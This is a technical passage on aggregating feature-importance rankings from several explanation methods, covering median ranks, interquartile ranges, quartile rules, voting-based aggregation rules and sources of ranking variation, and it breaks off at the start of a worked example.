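The median of a feature's seven ranks is the fourth when they are sorted from lowest to highest. Linear interpolation puts the first quartile halfway between the second and third ranks, and the third quartile halfway between the fifth and sixth. B's sorted ranks are 1, 2, 2, 2, 7, 8 and 8, so its median is 2, its quartiles are 2 and 7.5, and its IQR is 5.5.

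B's median rank is 2, because four of the seven methods rank it first or second. The other three rank it seventh or eighth. If M4 had ranked B seventh, the median would have been 7. With an even number of methods, the median can be a rank that no method gave. For example, adding an eighth method that ranked B last would raise its median to 4.5.

Leaving out B's IQR would therefore be misleading. Keeping only the comparisons on which all the methods agree also shows the problem. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does this for rankings from different models that perform about equally well. In the example, all seven methods rank A above C, D and E, rank those three above F, G and H, and rank F above H. They don't all agree on whether B ranks above or below any other feature.

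The IQR can hide disagreement too, because it covers only the middle half of the ranks. Feature A has an IQR of 0 even though M1 ranks it second.

### Choosing a quartile rule

Statisticians use several rules for quartiles, and with only a few methods the choice of rule can change the IQR a lot. Another common rule leaves out the median and takes the middle value of the sorted ranks on each side of it. With seven methods, the quartiles are then the second and sixth ranks. E's sorted ranks are 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so its quartiles become 3 and 5 and its IQR rises from 1 to 2.

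| Feature | IQR with linear interpolation | IQR without the median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5.5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1.5 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0.5 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 1 |

Features C and E have the same IQR under the first rule, but E's IQR is twice C's under the second. A reader comparing the two features would therefore reach different conclusions under the two rules, even though the ranks are the same.

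Software packages have different defaults. The Python library NumPy uses linear interpolation, whereas the quantile function in Python's statistics module gives the second and sixth of seven values. Excel has a function for each rule, QUARTILE.INC for linear interpolation and QUARTILE.EXC for the other. Flora and colleagues do not state which rule they used. For their nine storm rankings, linear interpolation would give the third and seventh values.

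No rule for computing quartiles is correct for every purpose, so an analyst should pick one, name it, and use it throughout. With seven or nine methods, a difference of half a place or one place between two IQRs may come entirely from the choice of rule, so it is too small to interpret.

### Sorting and plotting the features

Sorting the example by median rank puts A first, B second, C and D tied for third, and then E, F, G and H. An analyst might break the tie by smaller IQR, which puts C ahead, or by lower mean rank, which puts D ahead. Since the order depends on the tie-breaking rule, it is more honest to show the two as tied.

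A feature's median rank can differ from its place in the final list. E has a median rank of 4 but comes fifth, and no feature has a median rank of 5. Labelling the column "median rank" instead of "rank" avoids confusing the two.

Flora and colleagues plotted the ten features with the best median ranks for each model and drew a grey bar for each feature from the first quartile to the third. Where a bar was too long for the plot, they cut it off at the edge and printed its upper value. This keeps the other features readable but makes the strongest disagreements look smaller than they are.

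A bar also hides gaps in the ranks. B's bar runs from 2 to 7.5, although no method ranks B from 3 to 6. A small dot for each method's rank would show the two clusters. The dots for seven to ten methods fit easily, and colouring them by type of method can show whether the clusters match the difference between importance and relevance.

### How duplicated methods change the result

Adding two exact copies of M7 to the example shows how much including several versions of one method can affect the results, as cautioned in the previous section. The example now has nine rankings, so the median is the fifth sorted rank, and linear interpolation gives the third and seventh as the quartiles.

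| Feature | Median before | Median after | IQR before | IQR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

B falls from second place to a tie for last because M7, which ranks it eighth, now counts three times. B's sorted ranks are 1, 2, 2, 2, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8. The copies of M7 add no information about the model, but a reader who saw only the new medians would conclude that B hardly matters.

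Copies can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. F's IQR shrinks to zero because M7 ranks F sixth, and the copies fill the middle of F's ranks with sixes. With enough copies, this can happen even to B, the most disputed feature. Six extra copies of M4, which ranks B second, would leave B's median at 2 and reduce its IQR from 5.5 to zero, even though 3 of the 13 rankings would still place B seventh or eighth.

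Different methods rarely produce identical rankings, but SAGE and forward single-pass permutation produced similar enough rankings in the storm models that including both had nearly the same effect as counting one of them twice.

### Summarising the spread in one number

Analysts sometimes want to compare the overall disagreement within two rankings, for example before and after removing some features. In Part 2 of their study, Flora and colleagues introduced the weighted average feature ranking uncertainty, which combines the IQRs of the ten features with the best median ranks. Each IQR is weighted by the inverse of the feature's median rank, so an IQR of five places counts twice as much for a feature with a median of 1 as for a feature with a median of 2.

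However, the formula in the paper does not produce a weighted average. A weighted average is the sum of each IQR times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. The weights here are 1 ÷ median, but the formula divides by the sum of the medians. The two versions give very different results when calculated over all eight features in the example.

| Version | Sum of IQR ÷ median | Divided by | Result |
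|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 4.18 | Sum of the medians: 34 | 0.12 |
| Weighted average | 4.18 | Sum of 1 ÷ median: 2.85 | 1.47 |

The weighted average means that the middle half of a feature's ranks typically covers about one and a half places. B alone accounts for about two thirds of this average. The printed formula can't be read this way, because if every feature had an IQR of exactly 2, it would give 0.17 instead of 2.

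Flora and colleagues appear not to have calculated the statistic with the formula they printed. They report a value of 30.14 for the original hail model, which had 113 features and nine rankings. If those rankings contain no ties, the printed formula cannot give a value that high.

With nine methods, the smallest possible medians for the top ten features are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A feature has a median of k or better only if at least five methods rank it k or better. The nine rankings have 9 × k places in total at rank k or better, so at most 9 × k ÷ 5 features, rounded down, can have such a median. That allows one feature with a median of 1, three with 2 or better, five with 3 or better, seven with 4 or better, nine with 5 or better, and ten with 6 or better.

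These medians add up to 35, and their reciprocals add up to 3.73. Ranks run from 1 to 113, so no IQR can be more than 112. Even if all ten features had that IQR, the printed formula would give 112 × 3.73 ÷ 35, or just under 12. Larger medians would lower this limit, because they reduce the numerator and increase the denominator.

The rankings may have included ties, which could raise the limit somewhat. Flora and colleagues describe reflectivity as tied for first place with a median of 1. Two features cannot both have a median of 1 in nine rankings without ties, because each would need at least five first places. Even if all nine methods had two features tied for first, with the next feature ranked third, the limit would be only about 16.

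Dividing by the sum of 1 ÷ median removes the difficulty, because a true weighted average can be as high as the largest IQR. With the smallest possible medians, the top feature has 27% of the total weight, so an IQR of 100 for that feature alone would add 27 to the average. This is consistent with the hail model, where the methods disagreed widely about reflectivity.

The hail value supports the same interpretation. After Flora and colleagues removed many correlated features, about 30 remained, and the reported value was 2.82. Under the printed formula, the highest possible value for 30 features is a little over 3, so 2.82 would mean that the methods disagreed almost as much as they could. As a weighted average, 2.82 means a typical spread of about three places, which is much more consistent with the improvement that the paper describes.

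The mistake is most likely in the printed equation rather than in the calculation, but we can't confirm this from the numbers alone. Flora and colleagues submitted Part 2 in November 2022, and its public record lists no later version with a corrected equation. They have published the scripts that produced the figures, so anyone can check the exact definition there. The ranking uncertainty ratios in the previous section also depend on this definition, and an error in it would not cancel out completely in those ratios because the medians change with the set of methods.

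For new work, the weighted average is the better choice. The analyst should report it with the number of features and methods, because ranks can spread further in a longer list. The weighted average also depends on the quartile rule. In the example, it rises from 1.47 to 1.73 if the quartiles leave out the median.

### Software for comparing rankings

scikit-explain can compute most of the scores used in the weather study. piwheels' *scikit-explain* (2026), a page on a site that packages Python software for the Raspberry Pi, lists a new version from February 2026. The package's two guides to comparing rankings show how to plot the results of several methods side by side, but neither calculates a median rank or an IQR. An analyst who follows them has to export the scores and do the remaining steps separately.

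The settings in these guides keep the demonstrations fast but are not suitable for a real analysis. Both guides calculate SHAP scores for only 10 examples, compared with 50,000 per dataset in the weather study, and the newer guide shuffles each feature 5 times instead of 30. With so few examples, a second run could produce a different ranking, and the IQR would mix this random error with real differences between methods.

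Other packages compare or combine explanation methods in slightly different ways. xai-compare's *Release notes* (2024) list a comparison of how consistent explanation methods are, and another based on selecting features. Helix includes a function that combines several importance methods by majority vote. For each feature, it finds the most common rank and averages the scores from the methods that gave that rank. In the example, B's most common rank is 2, so its final score would come from only three of the seven methods, M2, M3 and M4.

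## How the median compares with other ways of combining rankings

Combining several rankings into one is an old problem in elections, where voters rank candidates, and a newer one in web search, where search engines rank pages. An analyst could use rules from either field instead of the median, treating the explanation methods as voters and the features as candidates. The choice of rule matters most for features the methods disagree about, such as B in the eight-feature example, which four methods rank first or second and three rank seventh or eighth.

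### The alternative rules

The simplest alternative is to average each feature's ranks and sort by the result. This produces the same order as the Borda count, an election rule from 1781 in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. B's seven ranks add up to 30, so its mean rank is 4.29. It comes fifth, behind A (1.14), D (3.29), C (3.43) and E (4.00).

The Kemeny–Young rule compares features in pairs. For each possible order, the analyst counts how many methods rank each pair the other way round, adds up these disagreements, and chooses the order with the lowest total. In the example, six of the seven methods rank A above B, and four rank B above each of C, D, E, F and G. The order A, B, D, C, E, F, G, H follows the majority on every pair, so no other order can have fewer disagreements. Its total is 29, out of 196 comparisons (28 pairs times seven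 methods). Moving B down to fifth, where the mean puts it, raises the total to 32.

Majority preferences do not always produce a consistent order. If three methods rank three features as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The analyst then has to search for the best order, and 30 features have more than 10³² possible orders. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even with four rankings, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They also give a quick way to improve any starting order, which is to take the features from the top down and move each one up as long as a majority ranks it above the feature just ahead. When the starting order is the mean-rank order, B moves past E, C and D, which produces the Kemeny–Young order. In other cases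 the result may not be the best order.

Reciprocal rank fusion comes from web search. Each method gives a feature 1 ÷ (k + rank) points, where k is a constant, usually 60, and the analyst adds up each feature's points. With k = 60, first place earns only about a tenth more points than eighth place, so in a short list the rule behaves much like the mean and puts B fifth. With k = 0, first place earns eight times as many points as eighth place, and B comes second. An analyst who copies the usual k from search engines, which rank far longer lists, therefore decides B's place unintentionally.

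Robust rank aggregation compares each feature's ranks with what random rankings would produce. It calculates the probability that random rankings would give a feature at least one rank as good as its best, at least two as good as its second best, and so on, and keeps the smallest probability. For B, the smallest is the 7% chance that at least four of seven random rankings would put a feature in the top two. C, D and E are each in the top five in all seven rankings. A feature would have only a 3.7% chance of this if the rankings were random, so all three finish ahead of B.

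An analyst can also give better methods more weight. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a version that squares the inverse of a feature's rank under each method, multiplies the result by the method's weight and sums across methods. First place is then worth four times as much as second and 64 times as much as eighth.

| Rule | B's place |
|---|---|
| Median rank | 2nd |
| Kemeny–Young | 2nd |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, k = 0 | 2nd |
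| Squared inverse ranks, equal weights | 2nd |
| Mean rank (Borda count) | 5th |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, k = 60 | 5th |
| Robust rank aggregation | 5th |

### What each result assumes about the dissenting methods

The mean takes into account how far each method's rank is from the others. B comes fifth by mean rank because M5, M6 and M7 put it at or near the bottom. If they had ranked it third, its mean would be 2.29 and it would come second. Using the mean makes sense if these three low ranks reflect something real about the model and are as informative as the other four methods' high ranks.

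Under Kemeny–Young and the median, a four-to-three majority is enough to put B second, however low the other three methods rank it. This makes sense if the low ranks come from a fault or random error. For example, if seven of nine methods rank a feature first and two rank it 100th, its mean rank is 23, and it drops out of any top ten. The median keeps it at the top, which is more useful to someone studying a model that depends on that feature.

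However, a change in one method's ranking can overturn a narrow majority. As the previous section showed, changing M4's ranking alone could raise B's median rank to 7. The same change would move B to seventh place under Kemeny–Young but leave it fifth under the mean.

Kemeny–Young also has a statistical justification. Suppose there is one correct order and each method produces a noisy copy of it, with the same chance, below one half, of reversing any pair. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. Dwork and colleagues point out that, under this model, the Kemeny–Young order is the most likely to be correct. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) gives the same justification.

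Explanation methods fit this description poorly. Importance and relevance can have different correct orders, as in the heating model, and closely related methods tend to make the same errors. If M1 to M4 measured importance and M5 to M7 measured relevance, neither second nor fifth place would be a good summary of B. Fifth place would be especially odd, since no method ranks B from third to sixth.

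### The theory behind the median

The median of a feature's ranks minimises the total distance to them. The distances from B's seven ranks to their median (2) add up to 18, while the distances to their mean (4.29) add up to 20.3. The mean instead minimises the sum of squared distances, so extreme ranks influence it more. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) states both facts for explanations in general.

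The median is also robust to a minority of extreme ranks. With seven methods, three can give a feature any rank, and its median will still lie within the range of the other four. A single method can move the mean by many places if the feature list is long.

Sorting features by their medians also gives an order that cannot be too far from the Kemeny–Young order. The proof uses two measures of distance between rankings. The Kendall distance counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in opposite orders, and the Spearman footrule adds up the differences between each feature's two ranks. Swapping two neighbouring features, for example, gives a Kendall distance of 1 and a footrule distance of 2. For any two rankings without ties, the footrule distance is at least the Kendall distance and at most twice as large.

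Dwork and colleagues showed that if the medians are exactly the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, without ties or gaps, no order has a smaller total footrule distance from the methods' rankings. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. The median order's total Kendall distance is no more than its total footrule distance.
2. Its total footrule distance is no more than that of the Kemeny–Young order, because the medians minimise it.
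3. The Kemeny–Young order's total footrule distance is at most twice its total Kendall distance.

The median order therefore has at most twice as many disagreements as the best possible order. This limit doesn't apply directly to the example, because its medians include a tie and a gap. Turning such medians into a full order can at most double the total footrule distance, so the limit becomes four times the minimum number of disagreements. *Comparing and Aggregating Rankings with Ties* (Fagin, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) develops the theory for cases where the rankings being combined contain ties.

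Several other rules have a guarantee too, so the median's guarantee is not a strong reason to choose it. *An Algorithmic View of Voting* proves that sorting by mean rank, median rank or the number of pairwise majorities won always gives a nearly optimal order. *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (2024) notes that even one of the original rankings, picked at random, is within a factor of two of optimal on average.

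In the example, the differences are much smaller than these limits allow. The median order has 29 or 30 disagreements, depending on how the analyst breaks the tie between C and D, and the mean order has 32. A randomly chosen method's ranking has 36.6 on average. These numbers measure closeness to the other rankings, not to how the model really works.

The median's main practical drawback is that it produces ties. With an odd number of complete rankings, every median is a whole number, so features with similar ranks often share one. Means tie less often because they can differ by fractions of a rank, as little as a ninth with nine rankings, although such a small difference may not mean anything.

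The other cost is lost information about the minority. B's median would be 2 whether the three dissenting methods ranked it third or last.

### Whether a combined ranking is more accurate than its members

Researchers often argue for combining methods on the grounds that no single method is best for every model. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), for example, cites a "no free lunch" theorem to this effect. But the lack of a single best method does not show that a combination will do better on a particular model.

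Bhatt and colleagues proved a more direct result. If there is a true explanation, the error of the averaged explanation is at most the average error of the individual ones. This follows from the triangle inequality. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, while errors in the same direction are averaged. The result holds for ranks as well as scores, so we can check it on B by supposing that B's true rank is 2, 5 or 8.

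| B's true rank | Average error of the seven methods | Error of the best method | Error of the mean rank | Error of the median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.57 | 0 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 8 | 3.71 | 0 | 3.71 | 6 |

The mean's error never exceeds the methods' average error, as the theorem requires. When the true rank is 5, some methods rank B too high and others too low, and the mean is closer than any of them. When the true rank is 8, no method ranks B too low, so no errors cancel and the mean's error equals the methods' average error. In the first and last rows, the best single method is more accurate than the mean because it matches the true rank exactly.

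Bhatt and colleagues conclude from their proof that by aggregating "we do better than when using one explanation function alone". This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because the proof compares the average with a typical method, not the best one. The proof also doesn't cover the median. In the last row, the median's error is 6, well above the methods' average error. At least half the methods must be at least as far off as the median, so its error can be up to twice their average.

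Rieger and Hansen (2019) gave a more exact version for squared errors in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. The methods' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their scores around that mean. For B's ranks, the variance is 8.8, so the mean's squared error is 8.8 lower than the methods' average in every row of the table. The mean's squared error is 5.2, 0.5 or 13.8, depending on the true rank. An analyst can therefore use disagreement to measure how much averaging improves on a typical method, but not how close the average is to the truth.

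### Early experiments

Rieger and Hansen also tested averaging on five image-recognition networks, combining five gradient-based methods and comparing the average with each of them and with LIME. The test removed parts of an image in order of their scores and measured how quickly the network's output fell. On four networks, the average did better than every individual method, by 0.5 to 3.3 points on a scale where most scores were between 70 and 87. On the fifth, it tied with the best method at 80.9. A second version divided each average score by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, which lowered the scores of parts of the image on which the methods disagreed. It did about as well as the plain average.

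These results are encouraging, but they concern heat maps for single images. Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo ran a more relevant test of the median in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). They generated 45 regression datasets with known feature importances, trained four kinds of model on each, and combined scores from permutation importance, SHAP and, for neural networks, integrated gradients. On data without noise, the average error was 0.095 for the median, 0.088 for the mean and 0.098 for SHAP alone.

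The best result there, 0.081, came from the same kind of majority vote as in Helix. These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets. On datasets with 60 features, the median was slightly worse than SHAP alone, at 0.106 compared with 0.103. Rengasamy and colleagues took the median of scores instead of ranks and pooled several models, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a median rank would do. They also acknowledge that combining the best method with weaker ones can give a worse result than using it alone.

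Combining rankings works better when the differences between them are random. Pfeifer, Holzinger and Schimek (2022), in *Robust Random Forest-Based All-Relevant Feature Ranks for Trustworthy AI*, ran three feature-selection algorithms 20 times each on the same data, with 20 relevant features and 480 irrelevant ones. With 100 trees, a typical run of the Boruta algorithm found half of the relevant features. Combining the 20 runs by the mean, geometric mean, median or robust rank aggregation raised this to between 79% and 84%. Combining runs of another algorithm, a regularised random forest, did not improve the result and sometimes made it worse. Different explanation methods have systematic differences as well as random ones, and averaging over runs does not remove the systematic ones.

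### Recent tests of voting rules

*Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voting rules can beat the best single explanation. The researchers applied ten explanation methods to two kinds of image-recognition network and four image datasets. They divided each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and looked for the 20 patches that most affected the prediction. To check the result, they masked those patches and measured the network's performance. They tried simple averaging, three of the rules above, and the Schulze method, another election rule based on pairwise majorities.

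They ran each voting rule in two ways. The first used the explanations without checking whether they fitted the rule's noise model, in which rankings become exponentially rarer the further they are from the correct one. The second used only the smallest group of leading explanations whose distances from the combined ranking fitted that model. The table shows performance after masking for one of the networks, where lower is better.

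| Rule | Everyday photographs, unchecked | Photographs, filtered | Skin images, unchecked | Skin images, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | – | 0.52 | – |
| Simple averaging | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

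Without filtering, all four rules did worse than the best single explanation on photographs, and only two did slightly better on skin images. With filtering, all four did better than the best single explanation on both datasets. The choice of explanations made more difference than the choice of rule, since the filtered scores for each dataset are within 0.02 of each other.

The improvement did not extend to every measure. On photographs, the best single explanation scored 0.34 on a related measure that tracks changed predictions, while the combined ones scored between 0.37 and 0.47, filtered or not. The filter also checks only whether the explanations scatter around their own consensus in the expected way, so it could miss an error that the methods share. Xu and colleagues did not test the median, and seven or nine global rankings would give far too little data for such a filter. Their results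 still suggest that a vote among all the available methods won't necessarily beat the best one.

In *WISCA*, Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025) built six artificial tabular datasets in which only three or four of the 10 to 75 features determined the outcome. They trained six kinds of model and combined scores from six explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Their own rule, also called WISCA, rescales each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 and gives local explanations more weight when the model is confident. For a two-class model, a prediction with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0 and one with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.96, even if it is wrong. For regression models, the weight falls as the prediction error grows.

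WISCA put the expected features at the top in four of the six datasets. It usually did better than taking a plain average or counting how often a feature appeared near the top. Its scores followed those of the best single method, so its main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which method that was. The test checked only whether the expected features came first, not whether they were in the correct order.

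Combining rank positions did poorly in this test, but Banegas-Luna and colleagues attribute this to ties among features with a score of zero. The average-rank rule from the previous section handles these ties correctly, so the poor result does not necessarily count against the median rank.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested weighting by quality on individual random forest predictions. They combined LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which looks for a simple rule that nearly guarantees the prediction. For each prediction, they measured the three explanations' complexity, faithfulness and stability, turned the results into weights, and used them to combine the rankings. They then compared the combined explanation with the original three on the same measures, using five datasets and five to ten predictions from each. They aimed only to keep the combined explanation from coming last on any measure.

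It mostly achieved this, but on one credit dataset, PAKDD2010, it ranked last or tied for last in faithfulness in the main tests. SHAP alone was the most stable on every dataset. The combined explanation was significantly more faithful than one of its components in only one of the ten main comparisons (two weighting schemes on five datasets). With samples of five or ten predictions, the tests could detect only large differences.

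Chatterjee and colleagues also found that summing squared inverse ranks worked better than a weighted rule based on pairwise majorities. Most of that advantage came from the complexity measure, on which the majority rule finished last on all five datasets. However, the formula for complexity uses only the set of ranks, so every complete ranking without ties gets the same score. The measure can reward ties, but it cannot show that one order of features is simpler than another. On faithfulness, the sum did better on the three credit datasets and the majority rule did better on the two health datasets. These results are not enough to choose between the two methods, or to prefer either to an unweighted median.

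### Combining models before measuring importance

Rankings sometimes differ because the models differ. Two neural networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. An analyst who wants to learn about the data rather than one particular network can either average the networks' importance scores, or average their predictions and measure importance on the result.

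*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining models before computing feature importance is usually more accurate than combining their importance scores afterward. Suppose the right prediction is 10, and two models predict 8 and 12. Each has a squared error of 4, so the average of their errors is also 4. The average of their predictions is 10, which has no error because the two models' mistakes cancel. Some importance scores compare the error of a model trained with a feature to the error of one trained without it. These scores benefit from the cancellation only if the analyst combines the predictions before calculating the errors.

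They derive the size of the benefit for that kind of score and squared errors. Apart from sampling error, combining B models first, instead of averaging their scores, multiplies the error in the importance score by ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ B, where ρ is the correlation between the models' outputs. With ten models, the error falls to 55% if the correlation is 0.5, but only to 91% if it is 0.9, because similar models make similar mistakes.

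The experiments used three artificial problems with 20 features, 512 examples and 100 repetitions. Combining neural networks first consistently gave more accurate scores and identified the relevant features more reliably. SAGE also benefited, but methods that shuffle a feature's values without retraining the model, such as permutation importance, gained much less. These methods use the same model before and after shuffling, so much of its error cancels out even without combining networks.

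Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank health study. A combination of ten models explained 62% of the variation, compared with 54% for the average single model. Measuring importance on the combined model and averaging the scores from single models both picked out well-known proteins such as leptin. The combined model also gave clearer evidence for two proteins linked to insulin, while the averaged scores had error bars that largely overlapped zero.

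These experiments compared several models under one explanation method, so they don't show whether a median over several methods is accurate. For someone studying the data, they do suggest combining the models first, then applying each explanation method to the combined model, and then taking the median ranks. This doesn't work for explaining a model already in use, because the combined model would make different predictions.

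## What the interquartile range says about confidence

The IQR measures only how much the chosen methods disagree about a feature. B's bar, from 2 to 7.5, does not mean that B's true rank probably lies in that range. Readers may take it that way because Flora and colleagues call the IQR a measure of ranking uncertainty, and a grey bar around a median looks much like the error bars in other scientific plots.

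A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time over many random samples. The procedure requires a random sample and a single true value that all the observations estimate. A set of explanation methods provides neither. Analysts pick methods because they are well known or included in their software, so the methods are not a random sample. There is also no agreed true rank. In the heating model, SHAP and permutation importance give opposite rankings that are both correct, so more computation would not make them agree.

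Even if the seven methods in the example were independent draws from some population of methods, the IQR would be the wrong interval to report. The range from B's second-lowest rank to its second-highest, 2 to 8, would be a confidence interval of at least 87.5% for B's median rank in that population. It misses the median only if six or more of the seven ranks fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of at most 16 in 128. Adding methods would narrow this interval but not the IQR, because the IQR estimates the width of the middle half of the population, which doesn't depend on the number of methods drawn.

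### Four ways to misread the spread

The IQR can be 0 even when one method ranks a feature differently from the others, as with feature A. A's IQR would still be 0 if M1 had ranked it last instead of second. With nine methods, the two highest and two lowest ranks can be any distance from the rest without affecting the IQR. In the storm data, two methods could rank a feature last of 113 while the other seven ranked it first, and its bar would have zero length.

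Features near the top or bottom of a list also have less room to move. Suppose seven methods shift a feature from its usual place by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 places. A feature that belongs in fourth place gets the ranks 1 to 7, and its IQR is 3. A feature that belongs in first place cannot move up, so its ranks are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its IQR is 1.5. The second IQR is smaller only because ranks stop at 1, so it is safer to compare IQRs only between features with similar medians.

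Wide spreads can also be misleading, because features with nearly equal scores can easily change places. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same predictions of the same models, changing the random sample of 100 rows that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. They compared the changes with those in artificial random data. On a credit dataset with ten features, the changes in the scores almost never exceeded those in the random data, but the changes in the top three features did in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method. Small changes in the scores were enough to reorder features with similar scores.

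Wide IQRs are most common in the lower part of a long ranking. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) compared SHAP rankings over 20 rounds of retraining for models that predict whether medical shipments travel by air. Across all 47 features, logistic regression gave the most consistent rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree-based models. But the tree-based models had the most consistent top fives. Balfaqih and Arief attribute the tree-based models' lower correlations to the many features with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise. Before worrying about a wide IQR, an analyst should check whether any method gives the feature a score large enough to matter.

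Methods that share a flaw can give the same wrong answer. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, treats high agreement between methods as a sign that the highlighted features are influential. This is reasonable only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. In the storm models, SAGE and forward single-pass permutation agreed almost perfectly, yet both did poorly in the faithfulness test.

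Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem within a single method. Repeated SHAP runs agreed much more closely when a few cluster centres replaced the random background rows. They then compared both versions with SHAP scores computed from the full training data. With cluster centres, the top three features for a decision tree on the credit dataset differed from the full-data result by more than the random reference in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random rows. Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error, because the cluster centres define a slightly different calculation. Still, anyone judging by consistency alone would have chosen the version further from the full calculation.

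### What chance alone would produce

An IQR of 5 is small in a list of 100 features but large in a list of eight. Random rankings give a baseline for judging its size. If many methods ranked p features at random, the middle half of a feature's ranks would run from about p/4 to 3p/4, so its IQR would be about p/2.

With only a few methods, the average IQR is lower under linear interpolation. Seven random ranks divide the list into eight gaps that are equal on average. The first quartile lies two and a half gaps from the top and the third quartile five and a half, so the IQR covers three of the eight gaps, or 3p/8. With nine methods, it covers four of ten gaps, or 2p/5.

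For the eight features and seven methods in the example, the baseline, which is the average IQR under random rankings, is 3. Seven of the features have an IQR of 1.5 or less. Feature B's IQR is 5.5, well above the baseline, because its ranks fall into two groups near opposite ends of the list, while random ranks would scatter over the whole list. Even under random rankings, a single feature's IQR can differ a lot from the average by chance. An analyst can estimate how much by shuffling each method's ranking a few thousand times and recording the IQRs.

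The baseline also helps to interpret the hail model from the weather study. With 113 features and nine methods, random rankings would give an IQR of about 45, and the reported weighted average was 30, two thirds of that. After many correlated features were removed, about 30 features remained and the weighted average was 2.8, compared with a baseline of 12. The methods agreed much better on the shorter list, even allowing for its length.

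Doing better than random is easy when many features are useless. In the freight study, the average rankings from different models had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 because most of the 47 features barely mattered in any model. But the top five features from two models had an average overlap of only 0.44, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no features in common. Removing the features that every method ranks at the bottom and ranking the rest again gives a more demanding baseline.

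### Separating the sources of variation

Rankings can differ for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Source | What changes between rankings | What a large spread suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The explanation method | The methods measure different things, or one has a fault |
| Random seed | The random draws inside one method | The method needs more samples or longer runs |
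| Data sample | The rows used to compute the scores | The analyst needs more data |
| Retrained model | The model itself | Different models can fit the data about equally well |

The usual procedure runs each method once, on one model and one dataset, so noise from the random seeds can widen the IQR. But the IQR doesn't include the variation that would come from resampling the data or retraining the model, because all the methods share the same rows and model. The IQR can therefore be small even when new data would change every method's ranking in the same way.

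When data samples are small, feature rankings can easily differ from one sample to another, even with the same model and explanation method. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) computed SHAP rankings for a model of bicycle rentals from 1,000 samples of 50 rows each. One order of the features appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with the month and the working-day indicator in different places, appeared in 29.1%.

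Retraining a model can change feature scores as much as drawing a new data sample. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) combined seven random samples of artificial data with seven random seeds for selecting a tree-based model, which gave 49 sets of SHAP scores. The data sample accounted for 37.6% of the variation in the scores and model selection for 40.6%. The remaining 21.8% came from noise and from specific combinations of sample and seed. The features were strongly correlated, which makes such models unusually unstable. When they averaged the scores of several independently trained models, the share due to model selection fell to 16.2%.

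The main source of disagreement depends on the dataset. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than changing SHAP's random seed on datasets of 392 and 988 rows, but the seed caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. These results are for single predictions. Global rankings average over many predictions, so seed noise should affect them less.

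How much explanation methods disagree also depends on the model. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of methods across many models that performed equally well. No pair disagreed the most across all tasks and measures, and some pairs disagreed the most on some models and the least on others. An analyst may therefore learn little about a replacement model from the IQR for the original.

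### Repeating each method

An analyst can separate these sources by running each method several times:

1. Draw several random samples of rows from the evaluation data.
2. Run every method on every sample, with a new random seed each time.
3. For each feature, compare the ranks that one method gives it across the samples.
4. Then compare the ranks that different methods give it on the same sample.

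Using the same samples for all the methods keeps the effect of an unusual sample from being mistaken for a difference between methods. The analyst can also isolate the effect of the random seed by rerunning a method on the same sample with a different seed.

Suppose three methods rank two features, X and Y, on three samples.

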